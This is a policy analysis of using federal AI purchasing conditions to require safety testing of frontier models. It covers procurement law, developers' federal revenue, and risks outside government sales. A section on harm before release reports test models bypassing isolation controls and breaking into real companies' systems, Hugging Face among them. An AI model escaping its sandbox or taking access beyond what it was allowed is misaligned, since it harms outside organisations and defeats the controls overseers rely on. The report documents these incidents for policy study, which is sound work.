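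Trump issued a more specific order on March 26, 2026. It bars contractors from treating people differently by race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring and contracting. Contractors must provide records showing that they comply, and those that don't comply can lose their contracts or their eligibility for future ones. In April, Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) described a deviation from the FAR to implement the order, which supports the claim that the executive branch can change contract terms within weeks.

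University and contractor groups challenged the 2026 order, and on October 14 Judge Adam Abelson declined to block it. According to Wiessner's *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (2026), Abelson wrote that the order prohibits only conduct "already prohibited by federal law". Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* adds that he read the order as applying only to work under the contract that contains the clause. The plaintiffs were somewhat reassured by this narrow reading and dropped the case two weeks later.

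Those rulings leave the Procurement Act question open. Proskauer's *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors’ Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities Challenged in Federal Lawsuit* describes a complaint arguing that the order exceeds the president's power under the act, but Abelson's reported reasons for denying the injunction concerned free speech and vagueness. National Law Review's *Federal Contractors Face Uncertainty as Multi-State Coalition Challenges Executive Order* (2026) describes a separate case brought in June by nineteen states and Washington, D.C. They rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. That case was still pending in mid-October.

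The government's wins in the cases over the diversity orders are of limited help to an AI testing condition, because the judges stressed that those orders demand nothing beyond existing law. No federal law requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, so a testing clause would create a new duty and the government would need a different defence.

### Speech outside the contract

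The First Amendment limits what the government can demand in return for its money. The leading case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition, holding that the government may decide which activities its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

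That case was about grants and a pledge of belief, so it doesn't apply neatly to a contract that requires a technical test. Running a model through a set of cyberattack exercises is mostly conduct. A condition that also requires a developer to publish its safety framework or report incidents is more difficult, because the company has to make statements it might prefer not to make.

A 2016 ruling from Texas suggests where legal challenges to safety conditions would start. Judge Marcia Crone blocked most of an order by President Obama that required companies seeking larger federal contracts to disclose violations of labour law. According to a legal analysis co-written by Carl Vernetti, she found that the order probably compelled speech unlawfully, because companies had to report unproven allegations that might be unrelated to government work. She also thought it punished contractors in ways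 that Congress had not provided for in the labour laws.

One trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a developer could make a similar objection to a clause requiring it to publish unconfirmed incidents involving its consumer products. It would have a much weaker objection to giving an agency confidential test results for the model the agency is buying. A rule that withholds contracts until the government approves each public release, as Carson proposed, might also lead developers to claim that releasing a model or its code is speech. Retaliation against a supplier for its public statements is a separate First Amendment problem, which Anthropic raised in its lawsuits against the government.

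### The preference for commercial terms

A condition that satisfies the Procurement Act and the First Amendment must also fit the rules for buying commercial products. Agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the FAR, which favours the terms sellers customarily offer other buyers. Goodwin and Salem, in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, argue that this makes it hard for an agency to demand training data, model weights or audit logs that no commercial buyer would get. They recommend Part 15, a slower procedure that lets the agency negotiate tailored terms. The Energy Department's clause on AI neutrality suggests that the preference for customary terms is not an absolute bar, but an agency that demanded special tests through a quick commercial purchase would risk a dispute.

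### Testing one model or every model

Suppose the agency from the earlier example, which wants an AI system to summarise claim files, requires that CAISI test the model. The agency can say that the system will handle private records and connect to its network, so it needs to know whether the model could help an attacker break in. This is an ordinary statement of need. Under *Kahn*, economy and efficiency include quality and suitability, and Pryor's opinion lets the president order agencies to include such a condition. A court that reads the act narrowly would probably accept the condition too.

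The agency could still lose if it asked for too much. It would struggle to justify a biological weapons test for software that summarises claims, unless staff or outsiders could use the underlying model for other things. It would also have a competition problem if CAISI had time to test only the largest companies' models. Accepting equivalent tests from qualified outside laboratories would help solve the competition problem.

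Now suppose the president bars agencies from buying from a developer unless it submits every frontier model it trains to CAISI. The government could give several reasons. A model sold to the public might help someone attack federal computers, which would cost the government money. A developer that caused a catastrophe might be unable to keep serving its federal customers. And many agencies use AI as an online service that the developer updates, so a model in training today could be the one they depend on next year.

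The argument from updates is the most convincing, because it concerns something the agency will receive, but it doesn't justify testing a model that the developer will never offer to the government. The argument from federal costs would cover every model, and it resembles Wright's reasoning about inflation. However, it has no obvious limit, because almost any rule that makes companies safer or healthier might eventually save the government money. Several appeals courts rejected that kind of reasoning for vaccinations.

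A supplier-wide condition would also be easier to portray as regulation, because it would govern what a company does for private customers, as the strike order did in *Reich*. A court might require clear permission from Congress for a rule covering an entire industry's most important products. Pryor might not agree, but he was considering a subset of construction contracts under a statute that several presidents had already used for the same purpose.

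A requirement to test only the model the agency will use is therefore much easier to defend in court. But it would let the developer sell untested models to everyone else, which weakens the case for purchasing conditions as a substitute for direct regulation. A compromise would be to require testing of the model in use and any successor the developer might supply during the contract. This would cover some models before release and still be plainly connected to the purchase.

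Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI memo, that the government was "reasonably likely" to use funding conditions for AI oversight. They gave no odds of a successful lawsuit because so much would depend on the details. They also concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

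### If Congress writes the condition

Tillipman calls an act of Congress the "cleanest" way to turn testing into a purchasing rule, and the case law supports her. If a statute required agencies to buy only from developers that test all their frontier models, the government would not have to link the requirement to economy and efficiency under the 1949 act. The major questions objection would no longer apply either, because Congress would have given the clear permission that the doctrine requires. Congress could also exempt the condition from the competition rules and the preference for commercial terms.

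Congress could change what presidents can require of contractors without writing a complete testing regime. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* notes that Congress could amend the Procurement Act to give presidents more power over contractors, or confine them to narrower "housekeeping" matters. Congress can also override a particular policy. In the defence authorisation act for 2012, it stopped defence agencies from requiring contractors to disclose political contributions, to forestall a possible executive order. A future Congress could use the same annual bill to require AI testing or to forbid agencies from asking for it.

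Congress cannot remove the First Amendment problem, however. Congress itself wrote the condition that the Supreme Court struck down in *Alliance for Open Society*. A statute requiring contractors to test every model and share the results confidentially with CAISI would have a good chance of surviving, but one requiring them to publish statements about products the government doesn't buy would be more vulnerable.

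## How much do frontier developers depend on federal money, and would they give it up?

Even a safety condition that courts uphold works only if the developer wants the sale. Federal spending on AI has grown quickly, but most of it goes to companies that don't train frontier models, and the developers' direct federal income is tiny compared with their commercial sales. Any leverage must therefore come largely from the other benefits of a federal contract, such as the confidence it gives other customers.

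### What the government spends on AI

The most detailed public count is *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, which covers 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had legally committed $7.2 billion under these contracts (the amount "obligated") and could spend up to $91.8 billion in total (the "potential value"). In the same team's 2024 report, the figures were $675 million and $4.6 billion.

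A contract counts if its description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This crude test misses cloud contracts that give an agency access to a frontier model if their descriptions use neither term. It also counts the full value of large contracts in which AI plays only a small part.

The rise is less steep than it looks, because "2024" and "2026" are the dates of the reports, not budget years. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) describes its new contracts as covering the year to August 2023, although the 2026 report has that batch starting in January 2022. The latest batch covers about two and a half years, so its $7.2 billion averages about $2.8 billion a year.

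A later Brookings article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), also misstates the earlier obligated sum as $355 million, which would make the increase about 1,900%, not the stated 966%. The $355 million is the potential value from the team's first report, in 2022. The 966% increase fits a base of $675 million.

Potential value is a poor guide to what a supplier stands to lose. Larson and colleagues found that agencies had not yet obligated any money under 226 contracts with ceilings of $15 million each and 25 with ceilings of $30 million each. Their ceilings total about $4.1 billion, roughly nine-tenths of the potential value in the 2024 report. In the 2026 data, obligated money is still only about 8% of potential value.

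The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the 2026 potential value of federal AI contracts. All other agencies together have about $1.1 billion, including $197 million at Commerce and $138 million at Health and Human Services. Only 28 of 441 agencies have any AI contract. A testing condition adopted by every civilian agency but not the Pentagon would therefore cover about 1% of the potential value.

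### How much reaches the developers

The largest federal AI vendors are mostly integrators, companies that build systems for agencies and may use someone else's model inside them. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as dominating total contract value. None of them is a frontier developer. Some of their federal income goes to developers as payment for models, but the published totals don't show how much.

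The developers' direct agreements are small by comparison. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. At their ceilings, the four agreements would total $800 million, less than 1% of the potential value in the Brookings data.

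Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus. The Pentagon agreement, at $100 million a year, would be 0.15% of that annualized revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, so the same $100 million would be at most 0.5%. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, it would be about 0.025%, although Google also sells the government cloud services under other contracts.

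Anthropic would not depend on the government even if it received the whole federal AI market, because that $2.8 billion a year would be about 4% of its revenue. CSET's argument that companies follow federal standards because the government is a major customer is therefore weak for frontier developers, at least in terms of revenue.

Anthropic's estimates suggest that it has more at stake than the Pentagon agreement. In March 2026 its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court that the company expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put the company's total annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025. Half a billion dollars is more than 5% of that, but less than 1% of the third-quarter figure. Commercial growth on this scale can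 reduce the government's leverage even while agencies buy more.

Some federal deals bring in almost no revenue. In August 2025, developers offered agencies their products at nominal prices through the GSA. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic also charged $1, and Google charged 47 cents. Losing such a deal would barely affect a developer's revenue. But companies that charge so little must expect something in return, perhaps paid renewals or a reputation as a trusted supplier. The prices are a sign that developers value the government as a customer far more than its current payments would justify.

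### The choice as an inequality

A developer that cares only about profit should accept a purchasing condition if

*federal profit + side benefits > compliance cost + cost of delay*

Federal profit is the contract's income minus the cost of serving the government. Side benefits include any business with other customers that the developer would lose without the contract. Compliance cost includes staff time, paperwork and access for testers. The cost of delay is the profit the developer loses by selling a model later.

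Delaying a model's release can easily cost a developer more than a federal contract brings in. If a new model adds 5% to annual revenue of $67 billion, it brings in $3.35 billion a year, or about $9 million a day. Releasing it 30 days late would then cost about $275 million in sales, while the Pentagon agreement would bring in at most $200 million over two years.

The table compares profits over one year in which the developer releases one such model and earns $100 million from the government. It assumes that 40% of each extra dollar of sales is profit. That margin, the 5% gain and the compliance costs are illustrative, not estimates of any company's finances.

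| Condition | Federal profit | Compliance cost | Cost of delay | Result before side benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | $40 million | $2 million | None | Accept: $38 million better off |
| Test the model the agency is buying, with 30 days' wait before delivery | $40 million | $5 million | $3 million | Accept: $32 million better off |
| Test every frontier model, with 30 days' wait before any release | $40 million | $10 million | $110 million | Refuse: $80 million worse off |

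The product-level test costs the developer little revenue because it can keep selling the model to everyone else while the agency waits. A supplier-wide test delays sales to all customers for the sake of one small contract. With these numbers, the contract would stop being worthwhile after a delay of about eight days.

The government could change the result, but it would have to triple the contract to $300 million a year to cover the shortfall. The Pentagon could afford that, but $300 million is more than the potential value of all the AI contracts at Health and Human Services over two and a half years.

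Faster testing would cost the government less than a larger contract. If CAISI's testers can work while the developer is still making its own final checks, the extra delay may be close to zero. The developer in the table would then accept even the supplier-wide condition. An agency that wanted such a condition would benefit from setting a deadline for the testers, but the condition is weaker if the developer can release an untested model once the deadline passes.

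The 5% figure could be too low or too high. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in one quarter, so holding back a model that drives much of that growth would cost far more. But some customers would buy the model a month later, and those sales would not be lost. Customers would also have less reason to switch if rival developers faced the same wait, as they would under a statute.

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest condition for developers to accept, partly because California already requires large frontier developers to publish one. That also means the condition would give the government little it doesn't already have. Developers have the most reason to refuse the conditions that would change their behaviour most.

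In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance, then redeployed them after the department lifted the restrictions. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might now hesitate before shipping its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Export controls apply whether or not a company sells to the government, so the department could disrupt Anthropic's sales to other customers in a way that an agency refusing to buy could not.

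### Secret work and useful credentials

Public contract data leaves out classified contracts, so the Brookings figures probably understate what defence and intelligence agencies spend. Developers also invest heavily to qualify for this work. According to the district court's order, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 its Claude model also received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified work. The time and money already spent should not affect a purely financial decision, but a developer that gave up its clearance might have to repeat the process, and rivals could take the classified work in the meantime.

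A federal contract may also help a developer sell to other customers. Tillipman expects a completed government evaluation to become a credential that developers can show to buyers. This is plausible for a bank or a power company that worries about cyberattacks and cannot test a frontier model itself. But a developer might be able to get the credential without a federal contract, through a voluntary agreement with CAISI.

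### What Anthropic told the court it could lose

The best evidence on side effects comes from the government's blacklisting of Anthropic. In February 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". The law behind that label lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage its systems.

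Anthropic sued in March, and three of its executives estimated the damage in court filings. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the losses depended on how customers interpreted the government's actions. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes his estimate that a narrow reading, under which contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. On a broad reading, customers would think any dealings with Anthropic endangered their own federal contracts, and revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon could fall by 50% to 100%. Allowing for how likely each customer was to take the broad view, he thought the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

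The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists more specific figures from the other executives. Ramasamy expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and prospective Defense Department contracts. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said a partner had replaced Claude with a rival model in a Food and Drug Administration project, ending an expected $100 million or more in future revenue. He also said the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and that another customer had paused a $15 million contract. According to Smith, a financial technology company halved its planned $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon.

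Smith's examples add up to about $300 million in sales. At the table's 40% margin, that is $120 million in profit, more than enough to cover the $80 million shortfall from the supplier-wide test. If refusing a safety condition led other customers to react this way, a profit-seeking developer should accept the condition, even though the federal contract alone would not justify doing so.

There are good reasons to discount the estimates. Anthropic was asking for an emergency injunction and needed to show serious harm. Some of the disrupted negotiations may still have led to sales. On March 26 the district court blocked the government's actions, which limited the damage. The company's annualized revenue reached $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum Group. The blacklisting clearly did not cripple its commercial business, though nobody knows how much faster revenue would have grown without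 the dispute.

A developer that declined a testing condition would also face a narrower ban than the one Hegseth announced against Anthropic. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The later formal designation was much narrower, and Anthropic told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. An ordinary purchasing condition would work more like Rao's narrow reading, because contractors could still use the developer's model for everything except the government work the condition covers. The developer's losses would then be closer to hundreds of millions of dollars than to billions.

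Developers would still face some pressure through contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that the design software company Figma built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. Figma warned investors that its government sales could suffer if the government barred Anthropic and Figma could not find a suitable replacement. A company like Figma may prefer to use one model that meets federal conditions for all its customers, since running a separate model for agencies costs more. Trade associations told the district court that some of their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. A developer that refused a condition could therefore lose private sales too, though probably not on the scale that Anthropic feared.

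### Fear of retaliation

A developer may accept terms, whatever the contract is worth, because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. Tillipman notes that the other frontier developers saw the consequences Anthropic faced for defying the government. Within days of the June executive order, OpenAI said it would comply and give the government early access to its covered models. That is weak evidence of fear, since the companies had to do little to comply and hoped to help write the details.

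Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had lost in the D.C. Circuit, a month after the California court largely ruled for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic also warned investors that, however the litigation ends, customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also sees a risk of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its stance on safety.

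This threat is a poor foundation for a safety policy. Officials can also use it to make a developer remove a safeguard, as they did with Anthropic, and developers will adjust to whatever the current administration seems to want. The threat may also make federal business less attractive. Anthropic told investors that selling to agencies carries added risks, including a change in the government's view of the company. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group, argued that the appeals ruling increased uncertainty for contractors generally. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in private sales could reasonably decide to keep its federal business small.

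### Do developers ever leave?

Tillipman's view that contractors fight over terms but rarely walk away fits the traditional defence industry well. She points out that industry opposition narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme and slowed it for years. But a company that makes missiles or warships has few other customers, whereas a frontier developer has millions. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, is a better test of how a company with many other customers behaves.

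Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, now one of the government's largest AI vendors. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit those principles and that it lacked some required government certifications.

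Leaving Maven cost Google little at the time. According to reports on internal emails, the work was worth about $15 million at first but might grow to $250 million a year. Alphabet's annual revenue was then well over $100 billion. The Pentagon also lost little, because it continued Maven with other companies. Threatening to leave gives a company little leverage when rivals are ready to take over the work.

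Google soon returned to defence work. In December 2022 it won a place, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, on a Pentagon cloud contract with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, and that summer it received its $200 million AI agreement. By the end of the year the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini to staff on its new GenAI.mil platform. The record over seven years supports Tillipman, although the events of 2018 did not, because Google gave up both a contract and the chance of a much larger one.

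Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was more costly, and the company knew it would be, because Hegseth had set a deadline and said what would happen if Anthropic missed it. According to the court record, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions, held to the remaining two, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It gave up the contract over those two terms but still tried to keep the government as a customer. It continued negotiating over contract language for several days after the ban, briefed agencies on its Mythos model in April, and later gave government partners access to it.

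The two cases can show only so much about purchasing conditions, because both companies were resisting military uses of their technology rather than a safety test. Google's employees pushed it to leave Maven, but few employees would push a developer to give up federal contracts to avoid testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. A developer that objected to such a test would more likely complain about the delay, the security of its model weights or the quality of the testing.

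A developer would probably stay in the federal market and bargain. The calculation above suggests it would ask for a shorter wait and a condition that covers only the model the agency is buying. Industry objections had already helped shorten the access period in the June order. If Tillipman is right that developers rarely leave, the greater danger to a supplier-wide testing condition is that they will negotiate it down to cover only the model being bought.

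## Which developers and which risks lie outside any government sale?

Developers that sell nothing to the US government or give their models away never face a testing condition, unlike a developer that accepts one but negotiates it down to cover only the model it is selling. A developer with many federal customers can still cause harm through a model that no agency has bought.

### Developers with no federal sales to lose

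Safe Superintelligence has nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the American company with two colleagues in 2024. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, it has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, and employs roughly 50 people. It has released no model, product or paper, and FutureSearch gave it an 8% chance of showing anything in 2026. The lack of releases is part of the company's plan. Its website promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Fortune (2025) reported.

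Safe Superintelligence may be far from the frontier, and outsiders have no good way to tell. But it has priority access to Nvidia's next generation of computing hardware and enough money to train a very capable model, which it could work on for years before it needed a customer. The government couldn't easily impose conditions on it through Nvidia either. A flow-down clause binds only subcontractors, and a company doesn't become Nvidia's subcontractor by taking its investment or buying its chips.

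Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have no significant federal business and little prospect of any, so a threat to stop buying from them would be empty. NASA and the US Navy told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek, soon after its chatbot became popular. Mistral, the leading French developer, is a less extreme case. It offers models through American cloud platforms, so an agency could use one without signing a contract with Mistral, and the cloud company might then have to pass federal terms on to Mistral. But Mistral also has European governments as customers and could probably do without American ones.

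All four of these companies publish the weights of at least some of their models, which lets anyone with suitable computers run a copy. Some American companies with federal ties do the same. In September 2025 the GSA announced an arrangement for agencies to use Meta's Llama models, which were already free to download. An agency that pays nothing for a model has no payment to withhold. OpenAI published two downloadable models in August 2025, the same month as its $1 deal with agencies. A condition on that deal would not have covered those models unless it applied to the whole company.

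Anthropic is outside the Pentagon's part of the federal market but sells to civilian agencies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit upheld the label in late September, with one judge dissenting. A month later the GSA expanded its civilian agreement with the company. Under that agreement, agencies get 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. A testing clause in the GSA agreement would therefore cover Anthropic, but a clause that only the Pentagon adopted would have little hold over the company, one of the leading developers, however large the Pentagon's share of federal AI contracts.

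### Harm before release

A new model exists for weeks or months before anyone can buy it, and the government may not know about it during training. Outsiders face little risk at this point if the developer keeps the model isolated, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, and staff can start to use the model. A contract clause that takes effect on delivery comes too late to cover either the theft or the internal use.

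Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, according to a later OpenAI technical report, the company's models bypassed the controls isolating them during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did much of this. The models were trying to complete the test, and OpenAI had not intended them to attack a real company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) described them as pre-release models, so the harm came before any sale.

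The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. The company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that one of the models was an internal research model and that the earliest case dated from April. Anthropic identified all three cases in late July, within two days of starting its review. Until then, a duty to report incidents would have achieved nothing, because Anthropic didn't know it had anything to report.

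In these cases, OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could do, as developers often do for CAISI's tests. A purchasing condition that requires more testing of dangerous abilities could therefore cause more such incidents, unless it also sets security standards for where the tests are run. A clause that requires only a CAISI result before delivery would not set those standards.

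The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary internal deployment, in which a developer's staff use a model for their own work. OpenAI concluded in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If staff use a new model with those safeguards on, the risk should be lower than it was in the tests. But the developer chooses whether to keep them on for its staff, and a purchasing condition on its public products wouldn't change that.

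AI research is the internal use that worries some advocates most. A developer can use its best model to design experiments, write code and help build the next model without selling it to anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that such automation could speed up progress towards every other dangerous ability while leaving humans less able to supervise the work. It adds that the evidence on whether this is happening is held by companies that have reasons to keep it private. The harm is so far only a forecast, but the gap is still serious for a buyer, because testing a finished product reveals almost nothing about how much of the developer's research the model did.

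### The unauthorised use of Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

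*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location with help from information that hackers had earlier taken from another company, Mercor. It reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

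The group used the model without permission, but none of these reports suggests that it copied the weights. This matters because a developer can shut an intruder out of its service but cannot take back a stolen copy. David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also assumed, without offering evidence, that China already had access.

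Lindner's point about numbers also applies to the "trusted partners" who would get early access under the June order. Each new partner adds people and computers that an intruder could use to get in.

A second intrusion in October also went through another company's technology. Security researchers used AI agents to reach Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), they reached some sales, personnel and IT data, but Anthropic said they had not accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic had noticed some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and closed off the access the same day. The case suggests that a security clause limited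 to the systems that serve federal customers would leave many other ways into a developer's network, though it is not evidence that thieves could have taken a model.

### Harm after release

Once a developer sells a model to the public, most of the model's users have no connection with the government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The people behind them used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers.

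Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common misuse is. The misuse in them came mainly through the company's widely available models. Federal agencies can buy models from the same families under the GSA agreement, so even a product-level condition could help reduce such misuse. If a test for an agency exposed a weak safeguard, the developer would probably fix it for everyone, though the condition would not require the fix outside the government's version.

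A downloadable model is harder to control because its users don't need the developer. On November 24, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government agency that advises on computer security, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining software meant for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

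Open models are only part of the explanation. API resellers sell access to models that still run on their developers' servers, so the developers could find and close the accounts involved. As Martin reports it, the NCSC didn't say how much of the rise came from open models and how much from resellers. It did say that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its post is therefore better evidence that open models make familiar attacks faster and cheaper than that they give criminals entirely new powers. A federal agency's terms with OpenAI or Google do nothing about copies of another developer's model.

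Restricting open models would also have a drawback for defenders, who sometimes need a model that will examine malicious code and may find a downloadable one easiest to get. Analysts investigating the Hugging Face breach switched to a Chinese model because of the guardrails on commercial ones, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*.

### What each instrument could cover

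The table shows the most each instrument could do about a developer that already sells to the US government, if officials write the rule well and enforce it. "Yes" under a statute means that Congress could cover the risk, not that any current bill does.

| Where harm can arise | Product-level condition | Supplier-wide condition | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | Partly, through security and notice duties | Yes, including orders to stop |
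| Internal testing and deployment | No | Yes, if the terms mention it | Yes, if duties begin before release |
| Automated AI research | No | Partly, through reports to the buyer | Yes, through mandatory reports and orders |
| Theft or unauthorised access | Only in systems that serve agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Release to the public | Only for models that agencies also buy | Yes, but release stays lawful | Yes, and release can be unlawful |
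| Copies in circulation | No | Only before the developer publishes the weights | Very little |

A supplier-wide condition could require a developer to protect its model weights and tell the government when it starts a very large training run. If the developer ignored the condition, an agency could stop buying from it, but the training would continue. A statute could let officials halt the run. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even during development, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026).

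Whether a supplier-wide condition covers internal deployment depends on its wording. Carson's condition requires approval before a release. OpenAI's research model was for internal use only, so it would not have needed approval before the Hugging Face incident. His May letter for Americans for Responsible Innovation lists "high impact internal deployment" among further risks for officials to consider reviewing, but the contract condition he proposed doesn't clearly cover it. Officials would have to add terms on how developers test and use models internally, and on what they must report.

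A supplier-wide condition is rated only "partly" for automated research because it could give an agency little more than information. The agency could ask what share of a company's computing power goes to AI systems that do research on their own. It would then need staff who understood the answer, and if the answer was alarming, it could only respond by buying elsewhere. A statute could require every large developer to report the same information in the same format, so that the reports could be compared, and could impose consequences other than the loss of the agency's business.

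A product-level condition may not protect a model from theft, even though agencies routinely set security standards for the systems they use. The model that serves an agency may have the same weights as the one that serves everyone else, and a thief needs only one copy, which could come from outside the federal system. To protect the model, a clause would have to apply wherever the developer kept the weights, including the computers it trained them on. Such a clause would cover much of the developer's business and would look more like a supplier-wide condition.

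For downloadable models, these instruments are useful only before publication, because they cannot recall copies afterwards. A supplier-wide condition could require OpenAI to test a model before publishing its weights, and a statute could forbid publication until the company had done so.

### How far a few large sellers take the argument

Most of the gaps in the table are under product-level conditions. Supporters of contracts can reasonably reply that they want a supplier-wide condition, which could reach internal deployment and unsold models. Such a condition wouldn't need to bind many companies, because frontier training is expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation limits its August blueprint to "a handful" of developers, those that have begun a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It notes that only the largest runs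 use that much computing. If most of those developers already want federal business, one eligibility rule could cover most frontier training in the United States.

This is a good reply for the largest American developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all signed federal agreements, and together they probably account for a large share of the country's frontier training, though nobody publishes figures that would confirm this. The models in the July incidents came from two of these companies, and a well-written supplier-wide condition would have applied to both if the civilian agencies had adopted it as well as the Pentagon. But the legality of such conditions is still doubtful, and developers are still reluctant to delay every release for a small contract.

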